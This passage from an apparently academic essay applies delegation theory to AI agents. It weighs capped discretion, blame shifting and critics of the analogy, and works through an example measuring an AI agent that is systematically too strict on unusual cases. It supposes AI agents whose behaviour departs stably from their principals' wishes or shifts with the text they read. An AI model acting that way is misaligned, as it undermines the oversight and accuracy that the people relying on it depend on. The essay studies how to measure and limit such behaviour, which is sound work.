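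This affects the four explanations of delegation differently. Expertise carries over best, since people use AI agents for knowledge or speed they lack. The argument that discretion rewards learning mostly fails, because nobody has to promise an AI agent influence over policy to make it read the evidence. Delegating to make a promise credible also fails if the principal can rewrite the agent's instructions at any time. Blame shifting may unfortunately carry over well, since officials who act through an AI agent might hope for the leniency that Hill's participants showed a legislature acting through an agency.

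### How far to trust the analogy

One argument for the analogy is that the results on capped discretion assume little about the agent. It must respond to facts the principal lacks and depart from what the principal wants in a fairly stable way. Developers can test directly whether an AI agent does both, whereas Epstein and O'Halloran had to use the president's party to infer what agencies wanted.

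Cheong and colleagues make the most thorough case against it. They argue that several companies and the user jointly shape an AI agent's behaviour, so it has no single principal to be loyal to. Liability also cannot deter a system that has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. They mainly target the legal doctrine, and the formal model of capped discretion does not depend on loyalty or liability. But they also raise a problem for the model, because there may be no stable bias to measure if an AI agent's behaviour changes with the company that configures it or the text it reads.

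The analogy therefore seems more reliable for setting limits than for designing incentives. To use it for a real decision, a principal would have to measure the AI agent's errors and its own on the same cases. Suppose an office takes 200 past cases and has a panel of experts study each one until they agree on the answer. Officials working alone have an average squared error of 0.083. In the 180 routine cases, the AI agent is too strict by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so its average squared error is 0.1² + 0.15², or about 0.033. In the 20 unusual cases, it is too strict by 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its average squared error is 0.2.

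Across all 200 cases, the AI agent's average loss is about 0.049, so delegating every case would be better for the office than delegating none. If officials do equally well on both kinds of case, delegating only the routine ones would be better still, lowering the average loss to about 0.038. An overall accuracy score would not have shown this. To divide the work this way, the office must be able to recognise an unusual case before assigning it. The estimate is also imprecise because 20 cases are too few.

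Stocker and Lehr likewise conclude that governing AI agents will depend on being able to measure misalignment. Misalignment is easiest to measure where experts can eventually agree on the right answer, such as whether a claimant qualified for a benefit. But how strict a chemical limit should be depends partly on how much weight to give workers' health against industry's costs. On questions like that, the test would measure how far the AI agent's preferences are from those of whoever chose the panel.
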